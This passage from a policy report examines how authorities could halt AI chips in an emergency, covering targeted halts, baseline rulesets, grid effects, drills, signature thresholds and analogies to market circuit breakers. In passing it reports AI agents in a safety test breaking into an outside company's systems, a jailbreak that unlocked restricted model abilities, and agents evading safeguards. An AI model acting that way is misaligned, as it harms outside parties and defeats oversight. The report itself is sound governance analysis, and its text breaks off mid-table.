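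If one fault in 50 spread to the whole fleet, the break-even for 48-hour staging would double to about $5,900 an hour. If one in ten did, it would be about $17,500. Both figures are still far below the one for a general halt, but they rise quickly because an escaped fault does 50 times as much damage as a contained one.

Engineers could make such faults less likely by sending the command only to the sites on the list, and by making chips reject any command whose list is empty or longer than a fixed maximum. Halting the entire fleet would then need a different kind of command. A targeted halt also makes it much easier to use the circuit breaker that Cloudflare plans, which blocks changes that spread too widely. Engineers know in advance how many chips should stop, so even one extra would indicate a fault.

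### A baseline ruleset for broad halts

If the authority can't narrow the target, it could make a broad halt less severe by letting chips fall back to restrictive baseline rules instead of stopping completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights because it would protect certain kinds of computation from whoever controls the licences.

Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of work that a baseline could allow. The first is anything that runs on a small cluster. A chip would have to verify that its cluster is small and that the cluster's connection to the outside is too slow for it to be part of a larger one. The size limit could roughly match the computing power that malicious actors could get anyway, for example from consumer chips.

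A baseline could also allow jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as inference on a named model with named safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. If authorities signed most popular models, many chips could run AI services on the baseline all the time, without an operating licence. Only developers would need licences for general use. Refusing those licences would stop most development while leaving most services running, without the authority having to choose individual chips.

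This works well when the danger is a large training run. It works less well after a theft of model weights, because the thief could run the model on small clusters that the baseline permits. It could work against some attacks by AI agents. If a signature covers a model only with its usual safeguards, the baseline would block the same model without them. It would then have stopped OpenAI's July tests, which ran without the safeguards used in its public products, but agents that had found a way around an approved model's safeguards could continue.

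The designers of flexHEG consider baseline rulesets technically very difficult, mainly because the guarantee can't be both permanent and easy to repair. The baseline remains after every other version has expired, so an owner who benefits from a loophole in the baseline can keep using that version. Petrie and Aarne note that even security flaws could be impossible to patch without the users' cooperation.

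Deciding how much to allow is also hard. Petrie and Aarne point out that a baseline that is too generous would limit what the system could govern, while one that is too strict would be almost the same as having none. A safe level may also become unsafe over time. The estimate used earlier is that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a permanent allowance of 16 chips could do as much as about 3,900 chips can today. Signed models carry a similar risk, because people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release, when nobody can withdraw the approval.

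Aarne and Petrie therefore think early governed chips might have to start without a baseline and gain one later. They also see a political benefit, because a state that could fall back on the baseline might accept rule changes without a veto. But they doubt any major state would agree to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

### When the authority has the wrong target

A targeted halt achieves nothing if the dangerous job is running on chips it doesn't cover. On 16 July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified the chips behind the attack on Hugging Face. An authority with only a suspicion has to weigh the chance of missing the job against the harm of stopping everyone.

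Let a be the chance that the target includes the dangerous job, and h the harm the job does each hour. Halting the other 980,000 chips as well would cost $2.94 million an hour in harmless work. If a general halt were certain to catch the job, it would be worth the extra cost when

(1 − a)h > $2.94 million.

h would have to exceed $29.4 million an hour if a were 90%, or about $5.9 million if a were 50%. A baseline ruleset makes a general halt easier to justify. If it kept 60% of the fleet's work going and still blocked the dangerous job, the threshold with a at 90% would fall to about $11.4 million an hour.

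Halting the right cluster may stop a run only temporarily, because an operator with a checkpoint could restart it on rented chips in another country. A halt order could target the model instead. Petrie and colleagues describe guarantee processors that log which other governed chips they have sent a model's weights to. An authority could use those logs to halt every chip that had received the weights, but it would lose track of the weights once a copy reached ungoverned hardware.

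A cloud company may run many customers' jobs in one building, so a halt aimed at the site or the company would stop all of them. A cooperative company could end only the dangerous job, which is more precise than any command that addresses whole chips.

Lists of chips will also contain errors, because owners sell, move and replace hardware. If 1% of a 20,000-chip list were wrong, the halt would stop 200 harmless chips and miss 200 that it should have stopped. The missed chips would hardly matter for a training run, since 200 chips would need almost five months to perform 10^24 operations, but they could be plenty to keep a group of AI agents running.

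Chips that an owner reports as lost are easier to single out for a halt. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could claim some chips had gone missing when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Other states could verifiably refuse to license those chips. If the chips really were lost, the refusal would not harm the owner.

Targeting also makes a halt easier to abuse. A general rule restricts the chips of those who make it too, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could use device-specific licences against particular users. An authority with a good register may still lack the right to single anyone out. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States, planned to open a register of very large electricity users in October 2026. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that federal regulators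 accepted the register but rejected rules that could have made new data centres among the first to lose power in an emergency, leaving that choice to state officials.

### Widening the halt as evidence arrives

An authority that isn't sure which chips are running a dangerous job could halt the most likely ones first and add more if the danger continues. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the job is in one cluster of 20,000 chips, a 20% chance that it is elsewhere among the same operator's 100,000 chips, and a 10% chance that it is somewhere else in the fleet. It halts the cluster immediately. If the harm hasn't stopped after two hours, it halts the operator's other chips, and after two more hours it halts the entire fleet.

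The average delay is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.8 hours. If the final halt lasts 24 hours, the authority stops 134,000 chips on average, which costs about $9.6 million in lost work, compared with $72 million for a general halt. Starting with a general halt would therefore be cheaper only if the job did more than about $78 million of harm an hour.

This resembles a staged rollout, except that the authority halts the most likely culprits first and uses evidence to decide when to halt the next group. Engineers also learn early whether the halt command works. The method works only if someone can tell within two hours whether the danger has stopped. The victim of a cyberattack could probably tell from its logs. If the danger is a secret training run, outsiders might not be able to tell whether halting a cluster ended the run or whether it was continuing at another site, and the operator would have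 four hours' warning to hide the model. The authority also needs at least one suspect to know what to halt first.

### Letting the power fall gradually

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and grid operators have to balance supply and demand from moment to moment. If a halt suddenly removes a lot of demand, frequency and voltage rise. Operators in Northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated, have already seen this happen without a halt order.

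The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, examined the first large case in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device on a power line failed. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, which caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Nearby data centres switched to their own backup power, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. About 1,260 megawatts of that dropped off at the third dip, because equipment at many sites stayed on backup after three disturbances within a minute until someone reconnected it by hand.

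The grid coped, though its frequency rose from the normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle, and operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage down. The data centres kept computing, and much of their load stayed off the grid for hours. An authority that tries to halt chips by cutting their grid supply may therefore not stop them right away.

The grid loses the same demand whether a site switches to generators or shuts down its chips, so the 2024 event is still a useful comparison for a halt. If each governed chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, used 1.5 kilowatts, a fleet of one million would use 1,500 megawatts. Halting all of them at once would remove as much demand as the 2024 event if they were in one region, but much less from any one grid if they were spread around the world. A targeted halt of 20,000 chips would remove only 30 megawatts.

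A larger event on 22 July 2026 suggests that the effects can spread. According to PJM, a fault on one line in Northern Virginia made data centres drop 2,970 megawatts of demand. This raised the voltage, and a second group of data centres disconnected in response. In total, about 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by the data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia, attributes the disconnections to designs that companies had copied from site to site, which made many sites react to the same disturbance in the same way. A sudden halt at one very large site could likewise push its neighbours onto backup power, even if they never received the stop command.

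Large sites could avoid this by cutting their power use over several minutes. If a cluster of 100,000 chips shut down evenly over ten minutes, its demand would fall by 15 megawatts a minute. The average chip would run five minutes longer, and the cluster could perform at most 1.2 × 10^22 more operations, about 1% of the MIRI draft treaty's limit. If that were still too much, the chips could stop the dangerous job immediately and run harmless calculations while their power use came down.

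When a halt ends, an authority should release a large fleet of chips in steps, even if it stopped them all at once, because NERC considers how fast large sites reconnect to be just as important as how fast power stations increase their output.

Grid operators would need to know about these sites before an emergency. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026) urged planners to record how fast each site's demand can rise or fall and whether the site trains models or runs them. It also asked grid operators to set up channels for giving data centres instructions. These measures are voluntary, but binding rules may follow. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to federal regulators in November. PJM's proposal aims to keep data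 centres connected during brief faults, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. An AI authority could use the same channels to warn grid operators before it halted a large site, but each extra person who knew about the order could also warn the site's operator.

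## Emergency rules agreed and tested in advance

Much of the delay in a halt comes from work that can be done before the emergency. Engineers can write the halt code years earlier, and approvers can settle when they would use it. A *precommitted emergency rule* specifies five things in advance: the *trigger* that permits a halt, the *target* it covers, the *action* the chips take, the *duration* of the halt, and the *authority* whose signatures activate it.

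Barnett and Scher want governments to build something similar, which they call an Off Switch. It would have several levels, which would differ in how long a halt lasts and which AI activities it covers. They leave the detailed design, including who would control the switch and when to use it, as an open research question.

### An example rule

The rule below is an illustration. It deals with AI agents that attack outside computers, the emergency that leaves the least time.

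| Part | What the rule provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two of three named incident-response teams confirm from logs that AI agents at a registered site have broken into an outside computer system, and the operator has not stopped them within 30 minutes of a warning |
| Target | Every governed chip registered at that site, up to a maximum of 20,000 |
| Action | Guarantee processors block their AI chips, leave the power on to preserve the chips' memory, and send a signed statement every minute |
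| Duration | 24 hours, after which the chips return to their previous ruleset unless approvers extend the halt |
| Authority | Any three of the seven approvers can activate the rule; an extension needs five |

The cap on the target limits a mistaken halt to about $1.4 million of lost work. The 30-minute warning lets a cooperative operator end only the dangerous job, but agents working at the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion would take another 120 actions in that time. The warning also helps an operator who is behind the attack to hide the evidence. A second rule could drop the warning and require five signatures instead.

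The rule is useless until someone knows which site to name, which nobody outside OpenAI did when Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion.

### Moving the delay to before the emergency

Suppose engineers need 48 hours to write and test a new rule. If the fifth approver signs 8 hours later and the rollout then takes another 48, the last chips stop 104 hours after the decision to act.

With a precommitted rule, engineers release the halt code through an ordinary staged rollout long before anyone needs it. They can spend weeks at each stage watching for problems. The code stays dormant on every chip until the stop command arrives as a short activation message. If the third approver signs after 3 hours, as in the earlier example, the chips that the message can reach stop shortly afterwards. Most of the remaining delay is the wait for signatures, which approvers could shorten by keeping an official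 with signing authority on duty at all times.

An early agreement may also be easier to reach, because while no state knows whose chips the next halt will stop, each has some reason to want fair terms. Once a halt is about to hit one state's data centres, that state has a reason to dispute every part of it. This argument is weaker for a state that owns most of the chips, because it already knows it is the most likely target. Song and colleagues are fairly hopeful about one of the five parts, carefully defined risk thresholds, which they list among the things that competitors might gain from sharing.

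### Why dormant code needs drills

A staged rollout of dormant code shows only that the code does no harm while inactive. Even if a million chips carried it for a year without trouble, engineers still wouldn't know whether it could stop a chip. Cloudflare's killswitch had the same weakness.

A *drill* is a planned activation of the halt on real hardware. It could have five steps:

1. A public random draw picks a site and a small group of chips there.
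2. Three approvers sign an activation message for those chips that expires after an hour.
3. Engineers time how long each chip takes to stop, and check that neighbouring chips keep working.
4. When the message expires, engineers time the restart and check that the interrupted jobs finish correctly.
5. The next drill moves to a different site, chip model or kind of work.

The drill has to use the same message format and code as a real halt, because a special drill message would test the wrong code. Using the real format makes a typing error more dangerous, since a drill sent with the wrong chip list would halt the chips on that list. The maximum list length limits how many chips such an error could halt, and engineers could set a much lower maximum for messages that expire within an hour.

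Some drills should check that chips ignore invalid halt orders. Engineers could send an order with only two signatures, or resend an old one whose serial number has already been used. In other drills, they could disconnect a site's network and check whether the chips stop when their licences run out.

A drill that stops 100 chips for an hour costs about $300 at $3 per chip-hour. If those chips are part of a training run on 10,000 chips, the whole run has to wait and the cost rises to $30,000. Engineers could let the owner save a checkpoint and pause the run first, but the drill would not show what happens to a chip stopped in the middle of a calculation. Engineers could reasonably run most drills on small jobs and a few on large ones.

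### How many drills are enough

If a halt fails with probability q each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 drills, this is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

A halt mechanism that failed 1% of the time or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing 300 drills without a failure. Passing all 300 therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of drills passed without a failure, so 30 drills give a limit of only about 10%, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

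A 1% failure rate may still be too high. If 1% of a million chips failed to stop during a general halt, the 10,000 still running could perform 10^24 operations in 2.9 days.

The trials also have to be independent. If engineers halt 300 chips at one site with one message, a single fault in the firmware or the network could affect all of them, so the test counts as closer to one trial than to 300. With six drills a week, each at a different site, engineers would reach 300 trials in 50 weeks. But changing the halt code makes earlier results much less informative. If the code changed with every three-month ruleset, engineers would need more than three drills a day to reach 300 before the next version. It would be better to keep the halt code separate from the ruleset and change it as rarely as possible.

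Small drills can't reveal faults that appear only when the whole fleet stops or restarts. Suppose a general halt ends and a million chips all request new licences within a minute. The licensing service would receive about 16,700 requests a second, compared with 12 a second when chips renew once a day. A drill with 100 chips would add fewer than two a second. If the service crashed at 10,000 requests a second, every drill would succeed but the real restart would fail. Engineers can look for this particular fault by sending artificial requests to the servers. They can also hold an occasional drill with 10,000 chips, although it would reveal only faults that appear at that scale.

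### Stock-market circuit breakers

Since 1988, US stock exchanges have had rules set in advance for halting trading. The *market-wide circuit breaker* stops trading in all shares and share options when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls too far below the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and industry advisers, sets out the current rule. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

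The exchanges test the 15-minute halts four times a year, but until 2019 they had never tested how to reopen on the morning after a 20% fall. While preparing for the first such test, they found that the main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways. They also found that one of the systems that distribute share prices would have rejected many closing prices after such a halt, because it treated a closing price as a trade and did not accept trades during a halt.

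The exchanges solved the first problem by dropping the special procedures. They now reopen after a 20% fall the same way they open on any other morning, and in 2021 they decided that this no longer needed its own test. Petrie's off-switch has the same advantage, since every ordinary restart also tests whether a halted chip can resume.

The 7% trigger dated from 2012, and the market first reached it on 9 March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, then again on 12, 16 and 18 March. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the market opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission made the rule permanent two years later. Its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), found that all of the more than 9,000 shares had stopped trading in time. About 900,000 series of options stopped too, but some options markets reacted late despite regular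 tests, and the exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades.

There is good evidence that the circuit breaker stopped trading, but weaker evidence that stopping helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market. The SEC called the evidence on this inconclusive, though it saw no sign of harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but also that investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. The evidence comes from four halts in one unusual fortnight, so it is unlikely to settle the question.

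The exchanges have had more trouble with the trigger than with the halt. In October 1997, the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, which was the first trigger but only a 4.5% drop, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When it resumed, the market fell to the second trigger, a total drop of 7%. Regulators then raised the first trigger to 10%. On 6 May 2010, the market suddenly fell 9% and recovered without a halt. The consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, according to the stock exchange IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), and in 2012 regulators lowered the trigger to 7%.

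A trigger for halting AI chips would need adjusting more often than the stock exchanges' trigger for halting trading, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. The exchanges now have to review their rule whenever the market falls 5%, even if trading doesn't halt. An AI authority could likewise review its triggers after every near miss.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From the start of 2016, a 5% fall in the main index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both triggers on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

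A common explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it locks them in, and so trigger it. China's triggers were only two percentage points apart, while the first two in the United States were six points apart, so traders in China had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt. It is less clear that the effect occurred in the United States in 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the trigger, but WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, analysed the trades and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

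### Withdrawing web certificates

A halt order for governed chips would probably meet more resistance than a pause in trading, because it would take something away from particular owners. Certification authorities, the companies that issue websites' certificates, have experience of this. A *certificate* is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. The authority that issued it can revoke it, and browsers should then stop trusting it. For certain faults, the industry's rules require revocation within 24 hours, with no exceptions.

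In July 2024, DigiCert, one of the largest certification authorities, discovered that it had left out an underscore in one of the checks it used to confirm that customers controlled their web addresses. According to its incident report, Rowley's *DigiCert* (2024), the company reported the fault at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but didn't finish identifying the affected certificates and start warning customers until 22:36, partly because the team that could search its database wasn't readily available. It then gave customers 24 hours to replace their certificates.

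Many customers missed the warning, and some took the email for a scam. Most could not replace certificates automatically. One customer went to court, and a few hours before the deadline a judge temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking certificates. DigiCert had also been hearing that critical infrastructure would fail. It asked browser makers about a delay, but Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks.

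Less than an hour after the court order, DigiCert decided to allow delays until 3 August. DigiCert (2024) asked customers who needed more time to describe their "exceptional circumstances" by email and give a completion date. The requests overwhelmed the team reviewing them, so on 1 August DigiCert extended the deadline for everyone who hadn't already replaced their certificates. DigiCert revoked all 83,267 certificates, but it took five days instead of one.

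DigiCert had no criteria for exceptions because it had not intended to allow any. When it allowed one, it couldn't distinguish a hospital from a customer who just wanted more time. A rule for halting chips should therefore list the exempt services in advance, or let them continue under a baseline ruleset. An authority that plans to refuse every exception needs to be sure it will still refuse when a hospital asks for one.

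The flood of requests is also a problem that appears only at full scale. In December 2024, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, proposed that each certification authority revoke 30 randomly chosen live certificates a year as a drill (Wilson, 2024, *MRSP 3.0*). Thirty customers asking for more time would not have overwhelmed anyone, so the drill would not have revealed this problem, though it would have tested other weak points, such as whether customers read their email.

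Some certification authorities objected that their contracts didn't let them revoke a working certificate just for practice. Others asked why an authority with millions of certificates should test the same number as one with a few hundred. Mike Shaver, who supported the proposal, wanted someone outside the company to draw the certificates in public. He thought an authority would be tempted to "roll the dice again" if the draw picked a major customer. Chip operators would face the same temptation if they chose which clusters to halt.

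The industry eventually required plans for mass revocation, but not live drills. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) passed in July with 29 of 30 certification authorities in favour and one abstaining. Since 1 December 2025, each authority has had to declare that it maintains a plan and tests it every year. *Mass Revocation Plans*, which sets out the requirement, calls for "specific, objective, and measurable thresholds" for activating the plan. The tests can be simulations or discussions around a table, but they must not revoke certificates that customers are using. An optional template in Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* suggests activating the plan when a fault affects at least 100 certificates, or 1% of the total.

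Live drills should be easier to accept for chips than for certificates, because a halted chip can resume its job an hour later, while a revoked certificate never works again and the customer has to install a new one. Chip owners might still refuse drills unless their purchase contracts allowed them from the beginning.

### Automatic triggers and human decisions

The US circuit breaker works without anyone's approval, so it is fast and nobody can accuse an official of picking the wrong moment. A computer can apply the rule because the trigger is a single public number. Governed chips could apply some triggers in the same way, such as a limit on operations, but others, such as signs that a model has become dangerous, need judgement. Barnett and colleagues suggest triggers based on what a model can do, for example whether it can copy itself to other computers without help. They consider limits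 on computation ready to use, but think defining limits on abilities still needs significant work.

Automatic triggers can produce many false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a million chips form 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips, and software checks each cluster once a day for signs of an attack. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, there will be about 36 false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once in ten years, there will be about 365 false alarms for each real attack.

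The table compares three ways to respond, assuming that a full halt lasts 24 hours and that a person takes an hour to examine an alarm and dismisses 95% of the false ones.

| Response to an alarm | Work lost to false alarms each year | Delay in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the cluster automatically for 24 hours | $2.6 million | None |
| Wait for a person to confirm, then halt | $130,000 | 1 hour |
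| Pause automatically for an hour while a person decides whether to continue the halt | $240,000 | None |

The automatic pause is as fast as the automatic halt and costs less than a tenth as much. Compared with waiting for a person, it costs about $104,000 more a year and saves an hour of delay every ten years, so it is the better choice if an hour of a real attack does more than about $1 million of harm. The 15-minute halts on stock exchanges serve much the same purpose, giving people time to assess what is happening.

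A short pause can still do damage if someone triggers it on purpose. A rival could fake an attack to stall a competitor's training run repeatedly. The exchanges allow each of the 15-minute halts only once a day. Chips could have a similar limit, but an attacker could then use up the day's pause before starting the real attack.

People may also change their behaviour near a trigger. AI developers have more control over this than traders, because a developer decides how large its training run will be, while a single trader usually can't decide how far the market falls. If 10^26 operations trigger a halt, the developer can stop at 9.9 × 10^25. That is acceptable if the authority has set the trigger well below the level it considers dangerous. Splitting one large run into several smaller ones is harder to deal with, although guarantee processors that pass their operation counts along with the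 data could detect some of it.

If the trigger is based on a model's abilities, a developer could delay the test that might activate it, or prepare the model badly for that test. The authority could fix the test dates in advance and have outsiders run the tests. It could also keep the exact trigger secret, which would make it harder for developers to stay just below it. But rival states could then no longer check that the same trigger applied to everyone, and they would probably insist on a public one.

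Barnett and Scher also point out that false alarms could be costly, but a trigger has to anticipate danger because a halt that comes too late is no use. They don't say how many false alarms would be acceptable in exchange for fewer missed emergencies. The right number probably depends on the action. A one-hour pause of one cluster can have a sensitive automatic trigger, but a general halt that stops $72 million of work a day should require a human decision.

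### Emergencies nobody foresaw

The next emergency may not match any trigger listed in a precommitted rule. For example, few people in 2025 would have written a rule for AI agents that break into another company during a safety test.

Triggers that describe an outcome instead of a cause reduce this problem. The exchanges didn't need a pandemic rule in March 2020 because their rule depends only on how far prices fall. The example rule applies whenever agents break into an outside system, whether a criminal directed them, a test went wrong or the agents acted on their own.

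Although the scenarios are specific, four general actions would cover a wide range of emergencies: stop the named chips, block new jobs above a certain size, switch to the baseline ruleset, and release chips from a halt. Approvers could agree on a catch-all rule for emergencies that fit no listed trigger. It would use the same tested actions but need five signatures instead of three, and would expire after a few hours unless approvers renewed it. Approvers would still have to decide what to do during the emergency, but engineers wouldn't have to write new code.

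This works only if the list of actions stays short. At 300 drills each, four actions need 1,200 drills. Drills should also vary the circumstances. When someone asked Wilson whether certification authorities could give customers replacement certificates before a drill, he thought they should sometimes make customers create new keys as well. A new certificate for an old key would have been useless after a flaw like Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that could expose websites' secret keys. Some chip drills should likewise assume that someone has stolen one approver's signing key, or that the licensing service is down.

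The prepared actions would still not cover every emergency. For example, a dangerous model might have spread to ungoverned chips. Even then, a general halt might keep it off the most powerful hardware while people look for the remaining copies.

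## Who may order a halt, and how it ends

A halt agreed years in advance still needs people to sign it on the day. The example rule for attacking agents let any three of seven approvers stop a site for 24 hours and required five to keep it stopped. These numbers affect how fast a halt can start, who can misuse it, and whether the state running the dangerous job can block it.

### How many signatures a halt should need

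There is a good case for requiring fewer signatures to stop chips than to change their rules. Approvers can usually undo a mistaken halt with the loss of some computing time, but a mistaken rule change may have effects they can't undo. For example, it could raise a limit and let a developer finish training a dangerous model before anyone notices.

Suppose each of seven approvers has a 60% chance of signing within an hour in a real emergency, and thieves have a 5% chance of stealing any given approver's key. Both figures are guesses, and the calculation treats the approvers as independent.

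| Signatures required | Chance that a genuine halt is ready within an hour | Chance that thieves can forge a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 98% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.0006% |
| 7 | 3% | Less than one in a billion |

Requiring three signatures looks like a reasonable compromise. It more than doubles the chance of a prompt halt compared with requiring five, and the chance of a forged halt order stays below half a percent. However, key thefts may not be independent. If all seven approvers keep their keys in the same model of signing device, one flaw could expose every key, and a higher threshold wouldn't help.

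Approvers could also misuse keys they hold legitimately by ordering a halt as an attack. Three allied states could stop a rival's chips shortly before it finished training a model, or while its army depended on them. A one-day halt of 100,000 chips would cost the owner $7.2 million in lost work, but the delay might do more harm than the financial loss.

People have already misused emergency powers in other systems. In April 2022, a thief used the emergency vote of Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, to take assets worth about $180 million. In August 2023, false stop signals halted about 20 trains in north-western Poland. Nobody was hurt, and services resumed within hours. The railway's signal could only stop trains, whereas Beanstalk's emergency vote could also move money. Likewise, a small number of approvers should be able to stop computation on AI chips but do nothing else. If three signatures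 could also rewrite a ruleset or unlock a model's weights, thieves would have far more to gain from stealing three keys.

Nvidia objects to any such power. In an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, it argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent weakness that the owner couldn't control and hackers could exploit. Critics replied that US lawmakers were asking for location checks, not kill switches, and that a documented mechanism outsiders can test differs from a secret backdoor.

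The first reply is a fair defense of the Chip Security Act, but it doesn't work for governed chips, because a stop command is a kill switch. The second is stronger, because Nvidia's argument applies best to a hidden switch with a single key, and requiring several signatures would make a stolen key much less useful. Signatures would not protect against a bug in the code that checks them. Leaving out the halt wouldn't remove this kind of risk either, because manufacturers already hold the keys that sign their chips' firmware, and a thief with those keys could do at least as much damage.

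### When the accused state is an approver

The hardest case for a treaty is a dangerous training run in an approver's own data centres. If a halt needs every approver's signature but any one approver can extend the current rules, an accused state could veto the halt and keep its own chips running.

A state could also use its veto to attack its rivals. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might find a way around the rules on its own chips and then block the update that would close the gap. If extensions also needed its signature, it could refuse to extend anyone's rules, so that its rivals' chips locked down while its own kept running.

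Suppose there are n approvers, a stop command needs s signatures, and each renewal of a licence needs e. The accused state and its allies hold m of the n keys. The others can send a stop command without them if

s ≤ n − m,

and the accused group can't renew its own licences if

e > m.

Both conditions are easier to meet when a halt needs few signatures and a renewal needs many, but this also makes it easier to halt an innocent state's chips. Everyone's chips stop if s approvers sign a stop command or if n − e + 1 approvers refuse renewals.

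| Approvers | Signatures to stop | Signatures to renew | What an accused state can do alone | Smallest group that can halt the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1 | Veto the halt and renew its own licences | 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | Neither, even with one ally | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | Neither, even with three allies | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Veto the halt and renew its own licences | 2 |
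| 2 | 1 | 2 | Neither | 1 |

With seven approvers, requiring five signatures to stop and three to renew seems a fair balance between the two dangers. With three approvers, any two can act together against the third. With only two, no signature requirement works, because either the accused state can protect itself or each state can shut down the other whenever it likes. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft treaty would have this problem at first, because it starts with only two members.

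Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to limit these problems, and each has a cost:

- *More signatures for extensions.* This stops one state from secretly extending old rules for itself. It also lets a smaller group hold everyone's chips hostage by refusing to sign, although some people might welcome that as leverage to demand more safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits.
- *Checks against secret extensions.* Proof of which rules chips run doesn't help if a state claims that some were lost, and how to build signing devices that refuse conflicting versions is still a research question.
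- *Votes instead of vetoes.* A supermajority could act against one state. Major states would probably demand enough votes to block changes alone, which would bring the veto back.
- *A veto over all AI development.* If renewals for research chips needed every approver's signature, any state could halt a suspected run by refusing. It could also stop all other AI research in the same way, though chips that only run finished models could continue.
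- *Limits on future rules.* Chips could reject any rule that disadvantages a particular state. Nobody knows how to define this precisely enough for a chip, and a halt aimed at a cheating state would break such a rule.

They also describe a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. States wouldn't have to fear harsh new rules, but nobody could add a halt later, so it would have to be in the chips from the beginning.

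Another option is recusal. Each chip could record the state that hosts it and ignore that state's signature when renewing its licence, so that chips in an accused state would need signatures from, say, three of the other six approvers. The state could no longer license its own chips, but it might move them to an ally first, and the other approvers could use the rule against it without good cause. Major states are unlikely to accept recusal for halts that could last months, but they might accept it for a one-day halt.

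### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that a single government can already make a company suspend access without a treaty or special chips. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

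The government never published the order, so its legal basis is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. That law lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

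Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, the narrowly written order halted two products for all users. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The public learned the reason from the press. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a company that CNN identified as Amazon had reported a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave Fable 5 abilities close to those of the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. Without an official explanation, outsiders couldn't judge who was right. Some speculated that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Defense Department.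 Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and what would resolve it.

The suspension ended in stages. In late June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 began returning to the public on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to vetted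 US organisations.

The suspension shows a weakness in using export law for emergencies, because the public had no criteria for judging when the order should end.

### The US bills of July 2026

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create emergency powers specifically for AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to the Secretary of Commerce. Under both bills, the orders would go to companies, and neither bill requires a halt mechanism on the chips.

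| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
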